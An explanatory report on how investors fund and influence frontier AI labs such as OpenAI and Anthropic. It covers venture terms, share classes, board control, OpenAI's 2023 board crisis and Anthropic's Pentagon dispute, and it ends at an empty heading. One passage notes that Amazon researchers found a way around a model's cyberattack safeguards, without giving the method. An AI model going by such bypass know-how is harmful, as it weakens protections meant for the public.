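# Investors and AI safety: what influence investment firms have on AI labs, and how fundraising bears on what founders say about risk

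## How do investment firms profit from AI companies, and what rights do they get?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors to pay for their growth. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Investors who cover such costs get a share of the company and usually some legal rights over it. They therefore have an interest, and possibly a say, in how the lab handles a technology that its founders describe as dangerous.

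Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass harm or that humans lose control of it, with human extinction as the worst case. Estimates of that chance range from almost zero to well above one in ten. People in the industry also disagree about whether a lab should train and release models as fast as it can or hold back until it understands them better, and about whether companies should accept binding regulation. A person's view on one of these questions doesn't always predict their view on the others. Someone can think catastrophe is fairly likely and still want to go fast, because they believe a careful lab should be the first to build advanced AI.

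The market's mood affects how much an AI lab can raise. In 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then scaled the plan back as AI shares fell. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributed the change in mood to worry about the cost of AI infrastructure and about new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. Marketplace reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already postponed the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

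### How a venture firm makes money

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young private companies, mostly with money from limited partners, which are pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and other outside investors that do not run the fund. The firm's partners choose the companies, negotiate the terms and often join the boards. A fund typically has a fixed life of ten years. The partners buy stakes in the first few years and then have to sell them, to a larger company or on the stock market, to pay the limited partners back.

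The firm earns an annual management fee, customarily about 2% of the money that the limited partners have committed, and a share of the profits. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) puts that share at 20% or more. If a $1 billion fund pays out $3 billion, the firm collects roughly $200 million in fees over ten years (many funds lower the rate in later years) and $400 million from a 20% share of the $2 billion profit. If the fund instead lost half its money, the firm would still collect its fees, while the limited partners would bear nearly all of the loss. These terms give the firm's partners good reason to favor companies with a small chance of becoming enormous.

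The way start-ups turn out pushes investors in the same direction. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, says that most new ventures fail completely, a few become extremely successful, and investors can tell them apart only by investing in steps and watching the results. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), describes the odds of success as low, extremely skewed and unknowable until someone has invested. A fund's return can therefore depend largely on one company. If a fund splits its money equally among twenty start-ups and nineteen return nothing, the twentieth has to return sixty times what the fund invested in it for the fund to triple.

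Venture firms' own results seem about as lopsided. Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds, claimed in a podcast that only 20 of some 3,000 US venture firms had consistently tripled their investors' money over two decades. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture firm where Verdiyan once worked, produced the podcast, and 董 summarised it in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*. Everyone in the conversation makes a living from venture capital, so the number deserves some caution.

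In the same conversation, David George, who runs a16z's investments in larger companies, said that too much money used to ruin a software start-up, because it hired a thousand people and lost focus. He said a frontier lab can instead spend the money on computing power, which directly improves the product. If he is right, investors should concentrate their money in the few labs already ahead, and the figures for 2026 fit that. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), using CB Insights data, reports that venture investors of all kinds put $698.3 billion into companies worldwide between January and September, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together took about a third of it. The number of deals fell by 18% over the same period.

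### What a stake can carry

Investors in a private company negotiate each of the rights that come with their stake. Venture firms usually take preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' ordinary (common) shares if the company closes or is sold for a low price. If the preferred shares are convertible, investors can also swap them for common shares when those are worth more. An investor with a board seat votes on strategy and on hiring or firing the chief executive, while a board observer can attend meetings and read the papers but can't vote. Investors often negotiate vetoes over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares, and information rights, which entitle them to accounts and budgets that outsiders never see. They can also release the money in stages, each subject to a condition.

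Kaplan and Stromberg studied how common such terms are in practice, using contracts from 14 venture firms for 213 investments in 119 companies, made between 1986 and 1999. Convertible preferred stock was used in 204 of the 213 investments. A company's venture investors together typically held about half of the claim on its value, compared with 30% for the founders. The investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of the financings, or 69% if the company missed its targets. They had a majority on the board in 25% of cases, and the founders had one in 14%. In the remaining 61%, neither side had a board majority, so outside directors whom both had agreed on held the deciding votes.

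The contracts studied generally gave investors full control if the company did badly and left founders with more control as results improved. In one case, investors gained voting control if operating earnings fell below an agreed sum. In about 15% of financings, investors paid only part of the promised money at the start, and in two of those financings they paid only 5% of it. Nearly four in five contracts let investors demand their money back after a period, typically five years.

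These companies were small by AI standards. In the median round, investors promised $4.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026, and the researchers got the contracts from venture firms they already knew. A founder with dozens of interested investors can also refuse terms that a 1990s start-up had to accept. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any particular lab, but the study does show what investors can ask for. About 9% of the financings included a condition tied to non-financial performance, and 11% included one tied to particular actions. An investor could use the same kind of condition to require a safety test before the next payment.

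The publicly known conditions on investment in OpenAI concern its corporate form and its progress. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, with $10 billion to come first and the rest by the end of the year. Investors could cut the total by up to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured as a for-profit company by 31 December, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*. A year later Amazon promised $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The headline gives the size of the round in Singapore dollars; it was 122 billion US dollars. On their face, these terms reward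 OpenAI for becoming an ordinary company or for reaching powerful AI sooner.

### Who invests in frontier labs

Start-ups normally get their money from venture capital firms, the economist Jay Ritter told Marketplace, but OpenAI has also had to raise money from big technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. These investors have different goals.

Venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz want the large gain described above, and many of them back more than one lab. Sequoia helped lead the $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May and had also joined the round that OpenAI (2026) closed in March. So had Altimeter, Coatue, Dragoneer and several others. An investor with shares in both labs has less to lose when one overtakes the other and does best if the whole field grows, so it would probably give little support to anyone who wants the field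 to slow down.

Cloud and chip companies have invested the largest sums. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Cloud and chip companies can profit both from their stake in a lab and from selling it computing power, on which it spends much of what it raises. Amazon's investment came with an agreement to host OpenAI's models for business customers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of stock in a separate sale. Those shares generally carry no vote, as Observer noted, so any influence the buyers have must come mostly from being suppliers.

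Sovereign funds invest for a state and may have national as well as financial aims. GIC and Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi all invested in Anthropic's May round. Hedge funds are private funds that mainly trade listed securities, often using borrowed money and betting on falling prices. Several now buy stakes in labs before the labs go public. Situational Awareness LP, a fund built around a forecast of rapid AI progress, was among Anthropic's investors in May. Philanthropic investors buy a stake at least partly for a public purpose, such as making the technology safer, and may accept a lower return or give the gains away. Ordinary savers have also invested, through mutual funds and, in OpenAI's March round, through banks that raised more than $3 billion from individuals.

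Five of the deals that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 give an idea of the sums and of who supplied them:

| Deal | Sum | Valuation | Who supplied the money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon $50bn, Nvidia $30bn, SoftBank $30bn, many funds | OpenAI; The Straits Times |
| Anthropic, May | $65bn | $965bn | Funds led by Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia; $15bn from large cloud companies | Anthropic |
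| OpenAI, November | About $11bn, first part of a round | $1.25tn | Coatue and T. Rowe Price among others | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic, November, stock-market listing | $81.3bn | About $1.5tn | Public investors | Observer |
| Anthropic, November, separate share sale | $26bn | Same price per share | Google $10bn, Nvidia $10bn, five other suppliers | Observer |

Anthropic had also raised $30 billion in the first quarter, and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion, according to KPMG (2026). Adding such totals together overstates the new money, because cloud companies had already promised the $15 billion they put into Anthropic's May round, and Google's purchase in November also counted towards an existing commitment.

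### What changes when a lab goes public

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration document called an S-1 for review by the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic announced its filing days after the May round closed, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. An S-1 describes the company's business and accounts, and has a section listing risks that could harm the company or its shares. Buyers can sue over a serious misstatement or omission, so lawyers tend to make that section long and pessimistic, whereas a founder speaking at a conference is much less constrained.

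A listing also lets venture investors turn paper gains into cash. In 95% of the financings that Kaplan and Stromberg examined, the investors' preferred shares converted automatically to common stock if the company listed on good enough terms, ending their special board and voting rights. The median contract required a share price three times what the investors had paid. Anthropic's backers will get their cash slowly, because most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days and the largest for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. At the listing price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of its shares. Later investors have gained less. A fund that bought in May, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, will triple its money only if the company's value reaches nearly $3 trillion, or a higher figure if the company keeps issuing shares.

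Public shareholders in Anthropic get little control, since they cannot outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The directors may lawfully give up some profit for that purpose. They largely decide how much, which is one reason their own financial interests matter.

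A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. A venture partner on a lab's board has one when voting on whether to delay a profitable release, and so does a fund manager who advises a government on AI rules while holding shares in chip makers. Neither has necessarily done anything wrong, and the fund manager's advice may be sound, but the people who rely on it have reason to want to know about the shares.

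## Can investors change what an AI lab researches or releases?

Investors have the most influence over a lab's research when the lab is new and few others will fund it. Once a lab has many willing backers, a single investor can rarely make it drop a project or hold back a model. Investors can still affect such decisions indirectly. In 2023 Microsoft helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees. In 2026 a phone call from Amazon's chief executive set off events that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models a day later.

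### Choosing a team and advising it

Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They needed capital to train their own models, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worries about catastrophic risk, led their first large funding round. An early investor helps decide whether a group of researchers gets to try its approach, but can't decide what the group will work on five years later. A group that one investor turns down may also find another.

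Investors also advise the companies they fund, but it is hard to tell whether the advice matters. If a venture firm's companies do well, the firm may have helped them, or it may have chosen companies that would have done well anyway.

Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, used new airline routes to separate investors' influence on companies from their skill at picking them. One example is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose venture investor was near Boston. The fastest flight between the cities stopped in Chicago until 1988, when Delta introduced a direct one. A new route like this makes it easier for an investor to visit, but it comes after the investor has chosen the company. If the company then improves more than similar companies whose investors got no new route, better picking can't explain the difference.

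The researchers had data on 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases a new route shortened the trip between a company and its lead investor, by 126 minutes there and back on average. They estimated the effect with this equation:

y(i,j,t) = β·T(i,j,t) + γ·X(i,j,t) + a(i,j) + m(i,t) + n(j,t) + e(i,j,t)

Here y is an outcome, such as the logarithm of the number of patents, for company i with investor j in year t. T is 1 once the quicker route exists and 0 before. X holds the company's age and stage of development. The term a(i,j) controls for permanent differences between company-investor pairs, such as distance, while m and n control for the effects of that year's events in the company's city and the investor's city. The term e is random error, and β is the effect of the new route on y.

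After a new route opened, companies applied for 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and their chance of either going public or being sold for more than $25 million rose by 1.4 points. Most of the change came one to two years after the route opened. Shorter trips for investors other than the lead investor had no detectable effect. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for young companies as for older ones.

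The researchers couldn't observe the visits. They sent a survey to 2,109 business-school and university alumni who had worked in venture capital, and 306 replied. Of those who replied, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. That makes the explanation plausible, though people in venture capital may overrate how much their visits matter.

The study is good evidence that an attentive lead investor can make a small company somewhat more productive, but much weaker evidence about what an investor in a frontier lab can do. Patents and citations measure how much a company invents and how often others build on its inventions, so a company could score higher on both without changing what it researches or delaying a product. The companies in the study were also far smaller than today's labs. If only lead investors matter even at small companies, an investor who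 owns a fraction of a percent of Anthropic probably has little influence through advice alone.

### Votes, vetoes and staged payments

An investor with a board seat can vote on whether to release a model if the board considers the question. A veto is a narrower power, because the investor can use it only to block listed actions, not to choose alternatives.

Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, its preferred shareholders elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Common shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, had the right to elect the remaining four. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter and found that Razavi had little formal power beyond her vote. If the board issued certain kinds of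 new stock without her approval, provisions protecting existing investors from dilution took effect.

An earlier charter gave the investors' director more power. Anthropic and its investors had listed certain matters in a secret agreement, and these needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, which meant five directors on a full board of seven. The four directors elected by the Trust therefore could not have decided those matters without another director's support. The matters may all have been financial, and loops suspected that an unpublished investors' agreement still gave Razavi some additional powers.

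Paying an investment in stages works best when the payments depend on goals that both sides can check, such as revenue or a change of corporate form. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it conditional on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, has a commercial interest in Anthropic, so its figure warrants some caution. An investor who withholds a payment must also be willing to see the lab miss its target or raise the money elsewhere.

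The threat is strongest when a company would otherwise run out of cash. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic did not depend on any single payment to stay in business. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1.

### Computing power and the threat to leave

Anthropic depends much more on its suppliers. The Tech Portal reported that by the time Anthropic listed, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal breakdown of the earlier draft: $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. All three companies also own shares in Anthropic.

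A supplier can affect how many large experiments a lab runs and how quickly it can offer a new model to millions of customers. It can also affect what the lab's engineers work on. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is the largest user of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, so some of Anthropic's engineers presumably spend their time getting models to run well on it. It is harder to see how a supplier could dictate which questions a lab studies with rented chips.

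If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would also put at risk one of its largest customers and the value of its own shares. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, but PitchBook (2026), which rates companies for investors, still regarded this dependence as a risk and wanted to see a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

AI labs often buy from the companies that invest in them. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, after it had agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. A deal like this gives a supplier a say over where the lab runs its models and a reason to want the lab to train bigger models and sell more of them.

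An investor that doesn't supply chips can threaten to leave, but shareholders usually leave by selling their shares to someone else, and the lab keeps the money it raised. Augment gives the example of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, which had owned roughly 8% of Anthropic. In 2024 FTX's administrators sold the stake to other institutions for a reported $884 million, and Anthropic did not have to pay anything back.

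If an investor refuses to join a lab's next funding round, it hurts the lab only if other investors refuse too. Anthropic's announcement of one of its 2026 rounds, on GIC's website, lists six co-leads and at least sixteen other significant investors. Investors who already own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic can't credibly threaten to start backing the rival. They could invest more in the rival, but it may not need their money either.

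Public investors can collectively put pressure on a lab by paying less for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation. A low share price makes new capital more expensive and employees' shares less valuable, which matters to a company whose commitments are several times its cash. However, directors can't tell from a falling price which decision investors dislike.

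### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors openly disagreed with its board. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day. The dismissal also endangered a sale of employees' shares. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, had been preparing to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many employees expected to make a lot of money from it.

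Over the weekend Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of OpenAI's staff.

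The board had few other options. Dario Amodei turned down a proposal that month to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, Observer reports. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and the share sale went ahead. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024.

The employees' threat to quit probably mattered more than the investors' lobbying. Investors had a whole weekend to change the directors' minds, but the directors hired another CEO. They gave in only after almost everyone who could build the company's models had threatened to leave. OpenAI could not have replaced its research staff in a week, though it could have looked for new investors.

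Although investors had no vote, Microsoft made the employees' threat believable because it could hire hundreds of researchers at once, had the computing power they needed, and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Thrive's offer gave the same people a financial reason to want Altman back. Some of them may have signed out of loyalty, or because they feared the company would collapse. The sequence of events doesn't show how many would have signed without the jobs or the share sale.

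There isn't good evidence that investors overruled a board worried about safety, though the crisis is sometimes described that way. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. OpenAI's summary of the review said that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The crisis still bears on safety indirectly, because the same investors and employees could have put the same pressure on the directors if Altman had been dismissed over a dangerous model.

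### OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

The directors' legal authority came from an unusual arrangement OpenAI made in 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake from the first round would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion.

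The cap was supposed to weaken investors' interest in extreme profits, such as those a company might make by replacing much of the world's labor. It would have made no difference to an investor hoping for ten or fifty times their money, who had as much reason as any other to want fast growth.

As OpenAI needed more money, investors made their funding conditional on removing the cap. Those who joined a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The 2025 round led by SoftBank had a similar condition, described above. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement because the restructuring affected Microsoft's existing rights.

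Investors got much of what they wanted. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The change also allowed OpenAI to plan a stock-market listing, which it has since postponed.

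The nonprofit kept control, however. OpenAI had proposed ending that control but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit can appoint and replace the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, directors deciding a safety or security question may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

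The restructuring is therefore the clearest case of staged funding changing a lab, because the funding conditions gave OpenAI a strong reason to change its legal form. Officials, not investors, secured the safety rules. It is uncertain whether those rules would hold in another crisis, partly because nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the corporation when the change took effect.

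### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders tried to settle who would control the company before they sold shares to the public. The company has five classes of stock, and only one was for sale in the listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The terms below come from the S-1, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Mowshowitz describe it.

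| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and votes on little else | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
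| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they decide general shareholder proposals and who fills the other three seats, and other shareholders can't elect a director the founders oppose. Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports from the prospectus that issuing more stock does not reduce the 50.1% and that the arrangement makes a hostile takeover harder.

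The founders also own ordinary shares, which gave each of them another 1.6% of the vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the vote. The extra votes widen their margin but don't change who wins.

Only the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the Trust can elect directors who will. It can elect four of the seven, which is a majority only if it fills all its seats. In early October 2026, loops wrote, one of those four seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break ties. The other three directors could then have blocked the three elected by the Trust if Amodei sided with them.

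The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust if enough employees agree. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing this through the Class E shares, which employees hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Linking votes to pledges favors employees who have given up part of their gain, and they may care more about the company's mission than its share price. But they work for the founders, so they are a doubtful check on the founders' judgement.

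Google and Amazon have no general vote, despite the size of their stakes. If they sell their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares, but the buyer would be in the minority for as long as the founders' share exists.

The founders' control will eventually end. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors at a time, and the Trust would normally still choose the majority.

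These rules do more to protect Anthropic from its shareholders than to guarantee safe decisions. The founders can refuse a profitable release they think is dangerous, but they can also insist on one that investors think is reckless. The board does have a safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed, its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the Trust. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the usual stock-exchange rules to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

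### Investors and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's investors had good reason to want a different decision in early 2026, when the company refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had demanded that AI suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have forced many military contractors to stop using its products. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails a court later released confirm that the two sides were fighting over these limits rather than over access to the models.

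Some investors privately pushed for a settlement. Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*, which relied on seven people familiar with the talks, reported that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with Anthropic's executives. Amodei had also discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Other investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. They told Anthropic that they still supported it, but some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonized Pentagon officials, and one person blamed "an ego and diplomacy problem".

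Most of Anthropic's investors stayed quiet in public. Albergotti reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so the silence doesn't prove that investors had abandoned the company. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about such a label but did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026).

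Anthropic went to court instead of giving in. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain risk label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Insider Monkey's *The Pentagon Doubled Down on Its Anthropic Blacklist* reported that a senior Pentagon official said a week after the ruling that the department still regarded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. By mid-October Anthropic was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the label (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

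The investors had a lot of money at stake and direct access to Amodei, yet the dispute was still unresolved seven months later. One reason, which some of them gave Reuters, was that he could not appear to back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. As at OpenAI, investors had to take the staff's views into account. The investors may have affected Anthropic's tone or its private offers, which outsiders can't see.

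Amazon had a much larger effect in June, apparently without meaning to. Nolan (2026) reconstructs the events in *The week that changed AI*. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a way around those safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Jassy mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other labs' models.

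The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes, then barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took the order as an effective ban and pulled its most powerful models.

Amazon's shares gave it no right to stop the release. Its technical staff found the weakness, and its chief executive could reach a cabinet member the same day. A large company with no stake in Anthropic might have done the same. Officials were already hostile to Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, so a similar call about another lab might have had no effect. The account of Jassy's motives comes from people familiar with Amazon, who have reason to describe the episode as an accident.

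### How much of the research goes to safety

Investors' influence on research might show up in how a lab divides its computing power between safety and other work. Anthropic says that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week of July 2026, but we can't tell from that figure whether investors raised the share, lowered it or had no effect.

The 6% share of computing power comes from a single week, which may not be typical, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Some safety research needs many people but few chips, so measuring computing power can understate it. The founders' beliefs, the staff's interests and the cost of training new models also affect the share. A lab with no outside investors might choose the same share, or might be unable to afford the research.

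A better test would resemble the airline study. It would follow the same lab before and after an investor gained or lost a particular right, and compare it with labs whose investors' rights had stayed the same. This would require labs to publish the share regularly, using the same definition of safety each time, and to disclose when their investors' rights changed.

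## Does investing in a lab in order to make it safer work?

Safety-minded investors have had little say over what labs do, but some of them have made enough money to pay for a lot of safety research. The best-documented case is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Whether his investments did more good than harm depends largely on how much of the money others would have supplied anyway and on the effects of giving a lab more money, both of which are very hard to measure.

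### Tallinn's reasoning and what came of it

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made a fortune selling his share of Skype. In 2009 he talked for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warned early on that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Tallinn had been a skeptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He later put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups.

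Jaan Tallinn told Semafor, "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." A funding round has limited room, so an investor who worries about catastrophic risk can take a place that would otherwise go to one who doesn't. The investor also gets to know the founders, can raise concerns with them, and can give any gains to safety work. In an online discussion in 2025, Tallinn described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He said his giving rises with his wealth and matters most if AI advances fast, which is also when AI shares should do best.

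The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this kind of bet mission hedging. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* she argued that a charity can sometimes do more good by owning shares in a company it objects to, because the shares pay most when the charity's work is most needed. Rauno Miljand, who helps run Jaan Tallinn's investment firm Metaplanet, reasons similarly about losing the bet. If Anthropic's value fell to zero, he said, it would probably mean that nobody had built superintelligence (AI more capable than people) and that humanity had gained some extra years. Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, reported his remarks in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, its summary of a Wall Street Journal profile.

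The profile also describes a 2011 call between Tallinn, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in the double digits and compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, and that what they thought of as defusing it might be the actions most likely to set it off. Ten years later, critics of Tallinn's investment in Amodei's company made much the same objection.

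Tallinn first tried this at DeepMind, where he was an early backer and sat on the board until Google bought the company in 2014. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, said the founders didn't want to listen to Tallinn and he failed to influence them. A board seat at a start-up also lasts only while the company stays independent. Tallinn then offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei there regularly. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he ultimately put no money in.

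Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. In 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million round that valued Anthropic at about $461 million. He was glad that a lab would focus on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, rather than taking one himself. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

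Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round on Karnofsky's advice. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says he invested through Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he funds, though other accounts describe the investment as his own. He has said much less than Tallinn about his reasons.

By April 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had declined to sign an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He complained that people in the labs were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy.

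Tallinn still regarded Anthropic as the most careful lab. He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. If that's right, the delay is a benefit of having a careful lab, but it is weak evidence that investors influenced Anthropic, since the founders had left OpenAI over safety before they took his money. In 2026 he said on a podcast that individual shareholders' influence had weakened as Anthropic grew, ERR reports.

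His friends and colleagues told the Wall Street Journal that he still believes a less careful investor might have taken his place, according to ERR News. So he seems to have lost confidence that access to founders can make labs safer, but he still seems to justify investing by this argument and by giving away the proceeds.

### Why Wei Dai turned Anthropic down

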